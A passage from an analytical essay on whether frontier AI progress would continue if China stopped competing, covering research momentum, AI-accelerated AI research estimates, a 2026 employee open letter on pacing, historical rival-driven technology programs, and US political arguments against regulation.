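times their original rate, where s measures how strongly better algorithms speed up research itself. The table gives the pace as a share of what it was before the freeze.

| Effect of better algorithms on research speed | At the freeze | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0) | 50% | 24% | 16% | 12% |
| Partial (s = 0.5) | 50% | 32% | 24% | 19% |
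| Enough to cancel the rising difficulty (s = 1) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The middle row applies if AI models do all the research labor, labor and experiments matter equally, and doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If s were above 1, progress would accelerate on a fixed number of chips. People who expect an "intelligence explosion" without more hardware in effect predict this.

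The inputs are guesses, especially how quickly improvements get harder to find. But a frozen budget is a realistic case for Anthropic, whose revenue already covers research on the scale of early 2026. On these numbers, momentum would keep progress at roughly a quarter to a half of its earlier pace after a year. Chips that companies have already ordered would keep arriving for some time, which would make the slowdown less severe.

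### AI that helps to build AI

The value of s depends on how much AI models speed up the research that produces them. Anthropic has published the most data. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic cautions that the increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below the poll's figure.

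Producing eight times as much code doesn't make a researcher eight times as fast, because coding is only part of the job. METR (2026) estimated in July that if coding had taken half of a researcher's time, the overall speed-up would be the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helped more with unimportant code than with important code. Even that range might be too high, since AI-written code can be wordier and some of it is barely useful.

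In May, METR (2026) criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and framing, and noted that people answer such questions inaccurately. Controlled studies have found much smaller speedups. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study in which AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought that result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

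METR's autumn assessment covered the models' progress as well as staff productivity. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and examining staffing, compute and the scores of unreleased models. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, roughly 2 to the power of 0.8.

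For AI to double overall progress, it must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra reasons that training compute keeps growing at its own rate, so algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, a range Cotra widens to two to three times to allow for uncertainty in METR's estimate. If labor and experiments matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't speed up, labor has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which is consistent with this estimate, although the same doubts about self-reports apply.

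If METR's July estimate of 2.3 to 2.9 times is right, overall progress would be only about 1.3 to 1.5 times faster by the same arithmetic. That estimate used data from the spring, and the models improved over the summer, which may explain some of the difference between the two estimates. But the difference is large enough that one of them may also be wrong.

The public evidence for a doubling is thin. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic trailed OpenAI for much of the period, so part of its acceleration may have been catching up. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August. Mowshowitz replies in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026)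 that the acceleration becomes clear only when analysts count models that companies use internally but haven't released.

In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested another possible explanation for the jump to Mythos, an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. METR rejected compute as the explanation after seeing Anthropic's internal records, but outsiders can't check the redacted evidence.

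The exact number matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled the pace. In the public version of an August report, the company said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

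OpenAI has described its own progress more cautiously. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results, and OpenAI expected the overall pace of research to rise less than the amount of code and number of experiments. By November, its agents were completing 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, or running trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

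This kind of momentum is expensive. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. At that rate, a researcher's agents would cost $5.75 million over 250 working days, far more than most of the people directing them are paid. Anthropic expects that if models could build their own successors entirely, the pace would depend on the supply of compute and on how quickly the models found ways to use it better. AI assistance produces more progress per dollar, but it also makes research depend more on whoever pays for the chips.

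### Why researchers keep going

Researchers have reasons to build AI that don't depend on China. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects AI's biggest humanitarian benefits to come from medicine, including treatments for diseases that nobody has successfully treated. OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will help solve alignment. Executives have an interest in presenting their work this way, but many employees seem to believe it too. Vie McCoy of OpenAI supports coordinated pacing but opposes a permanent pause, partly because AI might help eliminate death and disease.

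Curiosity and prestige are harder to measure. Karpathy's wish to be at the frontier during "formative" years suggests both. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI has said that AI went from understanding language to superhuman software engineering and breakthroughs in frontier mathematics in four years. Results like these give a scientist a strong reason to want to see the next model. But Jain cited them to argue that society needs time to prepare, so the same achievements can both attract and worry people.

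Automation may also change what researchers get out of the work. One Anthropic employee, who hadn't written any code for about five months, called the change a "crazy adventure". Another felt on good days that "nothing I do matters". Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder. As models do more of the research, its pace will depend less on human curiosity, because a company will be able to continue with fewer enthusiastic people.

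### The letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers warned of "a real risk that capability development rapidly accelerates" until people could no longer understand or control the resulting systems. They thought society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

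The appeal to Washington for a way to slow AI had 1,134 signers on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of that day's list, saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the total, 267 signed anonymously. The count later reached 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientists of Anthropic and Meta, but also recruiters and sales staff.

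The letter is evidence that many researchers would accept a slowdown, but it is weaker evidence that they would start one. Mowshowitz stresses that the signers asked for preparation, not for slower development now. Signing also carried fairly little risk, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios. The companies had a practical reason to want a more orderly system, because the government had restricted frontier models with few clear rules in the two months before the letter (Fortune, 2026).

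Most employees didn't sign. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The totals include people outside research, and not signing doesn't imply opposition. Still, we can't infer from the letter what the typical researcher wants.

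The signers' comments are more useful for judging what would happen without Chinese competition, because they give different reasons why nobody slows down. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought that American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China was a much larger threat. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing while competitors advanced. For people with these views, a verified Chinese stop would remove the main obstacle to slowing down. But it would not solve the problems raised by Jon Wolverton of Google, who blamed competition among the companies for limiting their work on catastrophic risks, or Toby Scales of Google Cloud, who warned against letting capital markets alone shape AI.

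Not all the signers who want restraints on AI want slower research. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted the industry to put more of its capabilities into safety without slowing research and development. IFP suggests shifting people and compute away from the riskiest kinds of automated research, and notes that AI might still improve much faster under that policy than it does now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, accused the letter's drafters of "softpedaling" the danger. Researchers who agree on a loose word like "pacing" could therefore disagree about nearly everything that would follow if China stopped.

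### Research without funders

A skeptic about momentum would say that frontier research uses so much compute that it stops when the funders stop, whatever the scientists want. Physicists couldn't save the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, after Congress withdrew its funding in 1993. Research accounts for more than half of Anthropic's compute spending, and volunteers couldn't cover that cost.

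Cotra's simple model shows why enthusiasm or better AI can't easily make up for lost chips. If labor and experiments matter equally, halving the compute for experiments slows algorithmic research by 29%. If AI did most of the work on the same chips, AI labor would halve too, and research would slow by half. Ten times as much labor could in principle offset a 90% cut in experiments, but AIs doing that labor would need chips too.

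Some useful research is cheap. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. Two human researchers had taken about a week to recover 23% of the performance lost through weak supervision. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people chose the problem and how to score it. Universities and small companies could keep making discoveries like this without the frontier companies' budgets, but turning them into better frontier models would still be expensive.

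The skeptic is therefore mostly right about a complete loss of funding, but China stopping is unlikely to cause one. A smaller or frozen budget is more plausible, and automation could let a company do much more research with that money. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, even a company with no rival and no extra money might improve its models quickly for a while. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to limit the research directly, by capping the compute companies devote to it or, as Lifland and colleagues propose, by making companies wait before using new models in research.

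## Rival-driven programs with and without a civilian market

If China stopped, AI would still have customers. Governments have started many technology programs to beat a rival. In some cases the rival later dropped out, and those cases provide a rough test of how much paying customers matter. The hypothesis is that after a rival drops out, a program continues if it has a civilian market (customers outside government who would pay for the technology without a military reason) and shrinks if it doesn't.

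### The bomb project after Germany

The historian Alex Wellerstein estimates in *The Manhattan Project* that the United States spent about $15 million on nuclear fission between 1939 and 1941. In 1944 the Army spent that much every six days. Fear of Germany accounts for much of the difference. The officials who ran American wartime science doubted that a bomb was worth the expense until British scientists persuaded them that one was feasible. By the summer of 1942, these officials believed Germany might be ahead. The German army had decided early that year not to make a major effort to build a bomb.

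The threat of a German bomb faded in November 1944, eight months before the first American test. The Alsos Mission, an Allied intelligence unit searching for German nuclear research, captured documents in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

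The Manhattan Project's total spending doesn't show how it responded. Employment had already peaked in June 1944, according to the nuclear history blog Restricted Data (2013), because contractors were finishing the plants that made uranium and plutonium. Building and running those plants took about 80% of the money. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $74 million for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, or 4% of the $1.89 billion total. Los Alamos kept growing and had more than 2,500 people at the end of the war.

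By the accounts of two of the bomb project's leaders, work at Los Alamos didn't slow after Germany surrendered, and it may have sped up. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, told a security hearing in 1954 that it had never worked harder to speed up than between Germany's surrender and the use of the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, told the same hearing that the work had not sped up, because it had been urgent from the start. The secretary of war had ordered Groves to save every day he could, and anyone who expected even a day's delay was supposed to telephone Groves directly.

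The project had acquired other purposes. In March 1945, according to a memo quoted in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002), Groves and the undersecretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would take away "the race element" but "would not remove the necessity for going ahead". Groves added that backing out would badly damage the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work. The main purpose was to win the war with Japan, although project scientists knew that Japan lacked the resources to build its own bomb. Some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told the physicist Leo Szilard that having the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable".

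The physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using a German bomb. Once it was clear that there wouldn't be one, Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds after the German threat disappeared. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat writes that the reason others gave most often for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others thought the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no such scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

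Few of the other scientists had the information that led Rotblat to leave in 1944, and security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons. Glenn Seaborg, who led the team that first isolated plutonium, recalled in an interview for IEER's *Always the Target* that until Germany surrendered, the scientists had expected to use the bomb on it. But they knew that Germany was losing. Early in 1945 the physicist Robert Wilson put up notices for a meeting at Los Alamos about why they were still building a bomb, and about 20 people came. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, Wilson recalls that Oppenheimer dominated the discussion. He says it ended in general agreement to build the bomb and demonstrate it, so that the founders of the United Nations would know it existed when they planned the peace. Wilson calls this a rationalization.

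Staff and spending fell rapidly from the autumn of 1945, after Japan surrendered. The United States had nine warheads in 1946 and 13 in 1947. The stockpile reached 170 in 1949, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, and grew much faster after the first Soviet test that August. The bomb project therefore fits the proposition if Japan counts as its rival. If the rival is the country that might have built a bomb first, the project does not fit during the nine months that mattered most. Its leaders expected to finish soon, and a team that expects to finish soon has little reason to stop when a rival does. Executives who believe that AI able to replace their researchers is a year away might reason the same way.

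### Warheads, moon rockets and a particle accelerator

The American nuclear weapons program had no civilian customers when the Cold War ended, and its output collapsed. The stockpile fell from 22,217 warheads in 1989 to 19,008 in 1991 and 10,027 in 2003, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021). By September 2023 it had fallen to 3,748, 83% fewer than in 1989, according to the Department of Energy (2024). The last new type of warhead, the W88, was first produced in 1988, and President George H. W. Bush ended its production in January 1992. In October 1992 he signed a law that imposed a moratorium on nuclear tests.

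The Soviet collapse wasn't the only reason the US nuclear weapons program shrank. The US stockpile had been shrinking since 1967, when it peaked at 31,255 warheads, even though the Soviet stockpile was growing. The government stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964. Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made the weapons' plutonium cores, stopped production in 1989 after federal agents raided it over environmental violations, and it closed permanently in 1992.

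The government spent an average of $3.64 billion a year on developing, testing and making warheads between 1948 and 1991, according to Brookings' *Expenditures for U.S. Nuclear Weapons Research, Development, Testing, and Production, 1948-1998*. For 1999 to 2008, after the program had lost its rival and stopped making new warheads, the government planned to spend $4.5 billion a year, about a quarter more than the Cold War average. Spending during the build-up of the 1980s was also above that average.

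It got that budget because it had a new justification. According to the physicist Roy Schwitters, the United States launched the Stockpile Stewardship Program in 1995 to keep the remaining warheads safe and reliable through experiments and computer simulations instead of explosive tests. The Congressional Budget Office's *Preserving the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (1997) set out four alternatives, three of them cheaper than the planned $4 billion a year. Costs have since risen a great deal. Axios' *U.S. to spend $1 trillion on nuclear weapons over next decade* (2025) reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate of $946 billion for all American nuclear forces from 2025 to 2034, including missiles, submarines and bombers. By then the program had rivals again in Russia and China.

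Apollo fits the proposition more closely. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, President Kennedy told James Webb, the head of NASA, that he was "not that interested in space" and that the priority was reaching the Moon before the Soviet Union. NASA received 4.4% of federal spending in 1966, its highest share ever. American astronauts landed in July 1969, which settled the race. NASA canceled three planned landings in 1970 and flew the last one in December 1972. Its share of federal spending was 1.0% in 1975 and has been around 0.4% in recent years.

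But about half of the fall came before the landing. NASA's share had dropped to 2.3% by 1969 because most of the expensive construction was finished and the Vietnam War and new social programs were competing for money. NASA had stopped ordering Saturn V moon rockets in 1968. In 1975 its budget, after inflation, was about a third of the 1966 level. In Richardson's model, that third would be close to the self-driven term, the effort that remains without a rival, though some of it was surely rival-driven because the Cold War was still on. The new justification was the space shuttle, which President Nixon approved in 1972 on the promise of cheap, routine flights. Communications satellites also came out of the space race, but they never needed a new justification because telephone companies and broadcasters had been paying for them since 1965.

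The main rival of the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant American particle accelerator, was CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, not the Soviet Union, though the project is often listed among the casualties of the Cold War's end. American physicists began planning the machine after CERN discovered three new particles in 1983, and a *New York Times* editorial that year was headlined "Europe 3, U.S. Not Even Z-Zero". President Reagan approved the collider in 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimates exceeded $10 billion, and Congress cancelled it that October, after the government had spent about $2 billion and dug more than a quarter of the tunnel. CERN was still pursuing its own large collider, which it approved the following year.

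The history *Tunnel Visions* (Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, 2015) blames the Superconducting Super Collider's cancellation on rising costs, poor management and a shortage of foreign partners, as well as the end of the Cold War. The same Congress kept NASA's planned space station, which survived a House vote in June 1993 by a single vote. Later that year the White House brought Russia into the station project, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to other countries. The station had no more civilian customers than the collider did, but it survived because it was given a new purpose, helping the former rival.

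### Chips and satellite navigation

In 1958 and 1959, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild invented the integrated circuit, the ancestor of the chips that train AI models. The first customers were the programs building the Minuteman II nuclear missile and Apollo's guidance computer. The figures in the next table come from John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), except for the last two columns, which are calculated from the others.

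| Year | American sales of integrated circuits | Average price | Military share | Military purchases | Other purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% | $4 million | $0 |
| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85% | $35 million | $6 million |
| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53% | $78 million | $70 million |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% | $115 million | $197 million |

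The American military bought chips when they were too expensive for anyone else, and its orders helped manufacturers learn to make them cheaply. If the Soviet Union had collapsed in 1962, the industry would have lost its entire market. In 1968, it would have lost a little over a third, and would probably have recovered within a year or two at the rate other customers were arriving. By the time the Soviet Union did collapse in 1991, the Pentagon was a minor customer. World semiconductor sales rose from about $51 billion in 1990 to $144 billion in 1995, while American defense spending fell.

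The American chip industry also had a rival that faded. Japanese companies overtook American ones in chipmaking in the 1980s, and in 1987 the federal government agreed to put about $100 million a year into Sematech, a research consortium of 14 American companies. The American industry regained the lead in 1993, and Sematech's board then decided to do without federal money after 1996. The member companies kept funding the consortium even though the Japanese industry had fallen behind, but it stopped being a national program when it let in foreign companies.

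The Pentagon began developing the Global Positioning System (GPS) in 1973 to guide its forces in a possible war with the Soviet Union. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, Reagan announced that civilians would be able to use GPS when it was ready. The Soviet Union collapsed before the network was complete, but the Air Force kept launching satellites and declared it fully operational in 1995. RTI International, a research institute, estimated in *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2019) that the system had brought American businesses and consumers about $1.4 trillion in benefits, around 90% of it since 2010.

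GPS supports the proposition less than those benefits suggest. Civilians buy receivers but pay nothing for the signal, so the satellites have always depended on the government. When the Soviet Union collapsed, civilian use was still small, and the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War was reason enough for the Air Force to continue. The Soviet equivalent, GLONASS, had no comparable civilian following. Russia completed it around the end of 1995, let it decay to about six working satellites by 2001, and needed another decade to restore it. Russia's economy had also collapsed, so the lack of civilian users explains only part of this.

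### The first AI race

An earlier AI race also had an Asian rival, Japan. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would run on logical inference. The planned machines would perform between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, roughly a thousand to ten thousand times as many as the best existing machines. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could take over the computer industry.

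DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, announced its Strategic Computing program that year and spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade. The agency wanted machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and it chose three military applications to demonstrate these abilities: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. Fear of Japan helped persuade Congress to support the program, while the weapons were meant to counter the Soviet Union.

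Both programs ended quietly in the early 1990s. The Japanese project finished in 1992 and cost around $400 million. It produced working parallel computers, but few people wanted them because ordinary commercial machines had become fast and cheap. The ministry offered the software free to anyone. In the United States, the official who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987 thought that AI had promised too much and cut its funding sharply. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, in *Strategic Computing* (2002), describe how the program's emphasis shifted from machine intelligence to high-performance computing, which could now be justified by its use in scientific research. The program ended in 1993.

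DARPA cut its AI research five years before the Japanese project finished, which counts against the view that the rival set the American pace. Japan's slow progress was becoming apparent by the time of the cuts and may have made them easier, but American officials mostly reacted to disappointing results at home. Fear of Japan had helped to start the program but wasn't enough to sustain its funding after those results.

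AI had paying customers in the 1980s. Companies bought "expert systems", programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, and the specialized computers that ran them. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* describes an industry that grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But the systems were expensive to maintain and failed on unfamiliar cases, and the market for the specialized computers collapsed in 1987. The market was small and shrank in the same years as the government program, for the same reason. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn more in a quarter than the whole AI industry did in its best year of the 1980s.

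### An airliner with rivals and no buyer

In June 1963 the airline Pan Am took options on Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing. The next day Kennedy announced that the United States would build a better one. Boeing won the American contract, and 26 airlines reserved 122 of its planes. The Soviet Union also developed a competitor, the Tu-144, which first flew in December 1968.

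On March 24, 1971, the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding for the American supersonic airliner, on which Washington had spent about $1 billion. Concorde and the Tu-144 were already flying, so the United States stopped when its rivals were ahead and still going, which is when, under race framing, a country should try hardest. Senators worried about the cost, sonic booms over land and damage to the atmosphere. Hardly anyone in Congress now thinks the decision was wrong. British and French airlines flew only 14 Concordes in regular service and retired the last of them in 2003.

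Customers can keep a program going if they pay enough to fund its next stage. The airlines that might buy the airliner in 1978 couldn't do that in 1971. They had put down modest deposits on a plane that didn't exist, the government was paying most of the development costs, and Boeing wouldn't continue with its own money. So although its customers were all civilian, the airliner is weaker evidence against the importance of civilian markets than it seems.

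The next table sets out all the cases. For the collider and the airliner, the rival never dropped out.

| Program | Customers outside government | Rival, and when the threat faded | Before | After | New justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | None | Germany, November 1944 | About 125,000 staff at the 1944 peak | Full speed until August 1945, then rapid cuts | Ending the war with Japan |
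| American warheads | None | Soviet Union, 1989–91 | 22,217 warheads in 1989 | 3,748 in 2023, with a larger budget | Reliability without tests |
| Apollo and NASA | None for Moon landings | Soviet Union, July 1969 | 4.4% of federal spending in 1966, 2.3% in 1969 | 1.0% in 1975 | Cheap, routine flights |
| Super Collider | None | Western Europe, never | About $2 billion spent | Cancelled in October 1993 | None |
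| Integrated circuits | Most buyers by 1968 | Soviet Union, 1989–91 | $51 billion in world sales in 1990 | $144 billion in 1995 | None needed |
| Sematech | Member companies | Japan, about 1993 | About $100 million a year from Washington | Continued without federal money after 1996 | Research shared with foreign firms |
| GPS | Buyers of receivers | Soviet Union, 1989–91 | Network incomplete | Complete in 1995 | Civilian use and guided weapons |
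| Strategic Computing | A few, briefly | Japan, by 1992 | AI at the center of the program | AI funding cut from 1987, program over in 1993 | High-performance computing |
| Supersonic airliner | Airlines with reservations | Britain, France and the Soviet Union, never | About $1 billion spent | Cancelled in March 1971 | None |

The programs without a civilian market all eventually lost most of their activity, but a new justification could delay that for months, as with the bomb, or keep the budget up for decades, as with warheads. The chip industry and Sematech are the best evidence that programs with a civilian market continue after the rival falls behind. Nothing in the table suggests that a rival's exit alone ends a program within a year or two when its sponsors have another reason to continue.

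### AI companies and defense contractors

Defense contractors depend on governments as customers. Lockheed Martin, the largest American contractor, had sales of $71 billion in 2024. The US government accounted for 73% of that, foreign customers, mostly governments, for 26%, and US commercial customers for about 1%. When the Cold War ended and the Pentagon cut its equipment purchases by well over half, contractors had no other buyers for most of what they made, so they merged. The Pentagon counts 51 major aerospace and defense contractors in the early 1990s and five by the end of the decade.

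Frontier AI companies get their money from outside the government. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne 2023) describes AI as "predominantly funded and advanced by commercial industry for civilian applications", unlike earlier military technologies, and asks how the Pentagon can persuade AI companies to work for it at all. The companies that Bowne surveyed and interviewed found the Pentagon attractive as a customer, but its procurement rules put them off. Groves did not have this problem on the Manhattan Project, because the government was paying to create an industry that nobody else wanted.

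No public source gives the military's full share of frontier companies' revenue, but known contracts allow an estimate. The Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI in June 2025 and to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. If Anthropic and OpenAI had each collected the full amount in a single year, the $400 million would be 0.4% of their combined revenue, which was running at about $107 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies may have signed larger contracts since, some of them secret. Even ten times as much would be less than 4%, well below the military's share of chip sales in 1968.

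So the American government couldn't end the race by ceasing to buy AI, even if China's exit left it with no military use for the technology. It could end the race by law, but stopping others from paying for AI is much harder than ending its own spending, which is how Congress ended the collider and the airliner.

The AI companies do have a few backers whose withdrawal would hurt them far more than the Pentagon's. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply much of the compute and own large stakes in the companies that rent it. OpenAI's plans depend on investors who expect it to gain many more customers, much as Boeing's supersonic airliner depended on funding from the Senate. But OpenAI already has a large business, which Boeing's airliner never had. If OpenAI's backers lost faith, it would have to shrink to a size that revenue from its customers could support.

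Investors in different companies also tend to lose confidence at the same time, as buyers of expert systems did in 1987. A market of thousands of customers and dozens of investors then behaves somewhat like a single buyer. Such a shared loss of confidence is the most plausible way for AI to lose its civilian funding. Neither the collapse of the 1980s nor the sell-off of late 2026 had much to do with a rival dropping out.

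### How much nine cases can show

There are only nine cases, chosen by people who already knew how they turned out. Chips come to mind as a military technology with a civilian market because that market became enormous. A longer list would include less successful examples, such as nuclear power, which grew out of the bomb project and the Navy's submarine reactors. Electricity companies were paying customers, but they later cancelled every American reactor they ordered between 1975 and 2000. They cancelled because of costs and slower growth in demand for electricity, while the Soviet Union was still a rival.

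The pattern is weak statistical evidence. A simple calculation can leave out the airliner, whose customers had only made reservations. It can then count the four programs without a market as having shrunk, and the three with one (chips, Sematech and GPS) as having grown or continued. If a market made no difference and these outcomes fell at random, the three survivors would be the three programs with a market one time in 35. Adding Strategic Computing, which had a market but shrank anyway, raises that to one in 14. Both figures make the pattern look stronger than it is. They count the warhead program as having shrunk, though only its output did, and treat the collider as if its rival had gone. They also assume that the cases are independent, although several depend on the end of the Cold War.

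A civilian market may also be only a proxy for usefulness, and useful technologies tend to continue for many reasons, including military ones. GPS would probably have survived on its military value alone. The better cases still show, without needing statistics, that a program can continue without its original sponsor if its customers cover its costs. Sematech continued this way, and the chip industry did so many times over. According to Anthropic's accounts, its customers now cover the cost of its existing research, but not of its planned expansion.

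A more serious limitation is that these histories record spending and output, while the question about the AI race is about pace. Civil aviation had a market throughout, and air travel has grown many times over since the Senate vote of 1971. Yet aircraft speed, which governments had pushed in order to beat a rival, stopped increasing. Airlines wanted cheaper seats, and manufacturers worked on fuel consumption. A Boeing 787 cruises at about 85% of the speed of sound, hardly faster than the jets of the 1960s, and a spy plane still holds the speed record for a crewed jet aircraft, which it set in 1976.

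AI could go the same way if customers came to prefer cheaper models to smarter ones. For now, the two industries differ greatly because a faster plane does the same job as a slower one, while a more capable model can do jobs its predecessor couldn't. Customers have so far paid rapidly growing amounts for those jobs.

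## Would governments ease off?

The US government buys too little AI to slow the industry by cancelling its orders, so it would have to use the law, for example by capping the compute each company uses for research. American officials who oppose such laws usually give China as the reason. If China fell behind or stopped, they would have to accept the laws or find another reason to oppose them.

### The reason officials give

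In September 2026, while the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slower pace, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to answer for what they create but thought it important to stay ahead of China, according to Qi Xijia's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. President Trump was reluctant to add guardrails when he hosted Xi Jinping that month because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China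 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

If these are the officials' real reasons, a Chinese stop should make binding rules much easier to pass, because the country would lose no ground to a stopped rival by limiting every American company. Bessent has also linked cooperation to an American lead. In May, he doubted that the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were leading, as Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

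Companies have used the same argument against regulation for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. The site said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times in arguing for data centers, government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation focused on catastrophic risks, and isn't a neutral observer, but these examples are on the public record.

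If AI companies cite competition with China cynically, they will look for another argument when that one stops working. But they presumably chose it because it works better than the alternatives, so their lobbyists would have to rely on a weaker one. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

Voters would probably not oppose a slowdown. In a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, 50% of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a very powerful system, through safety restrictions and tests, while 23% wanted to build one as fast as possible to outpace China. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development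 slowed. About four in five also thought it important that America have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both safety rules and an American lead. Respondents in these polls did not have to choose between a slower America and a China that was certain to overtake it, and they would not face that choice if China stopped.

### An argument for any size of gap

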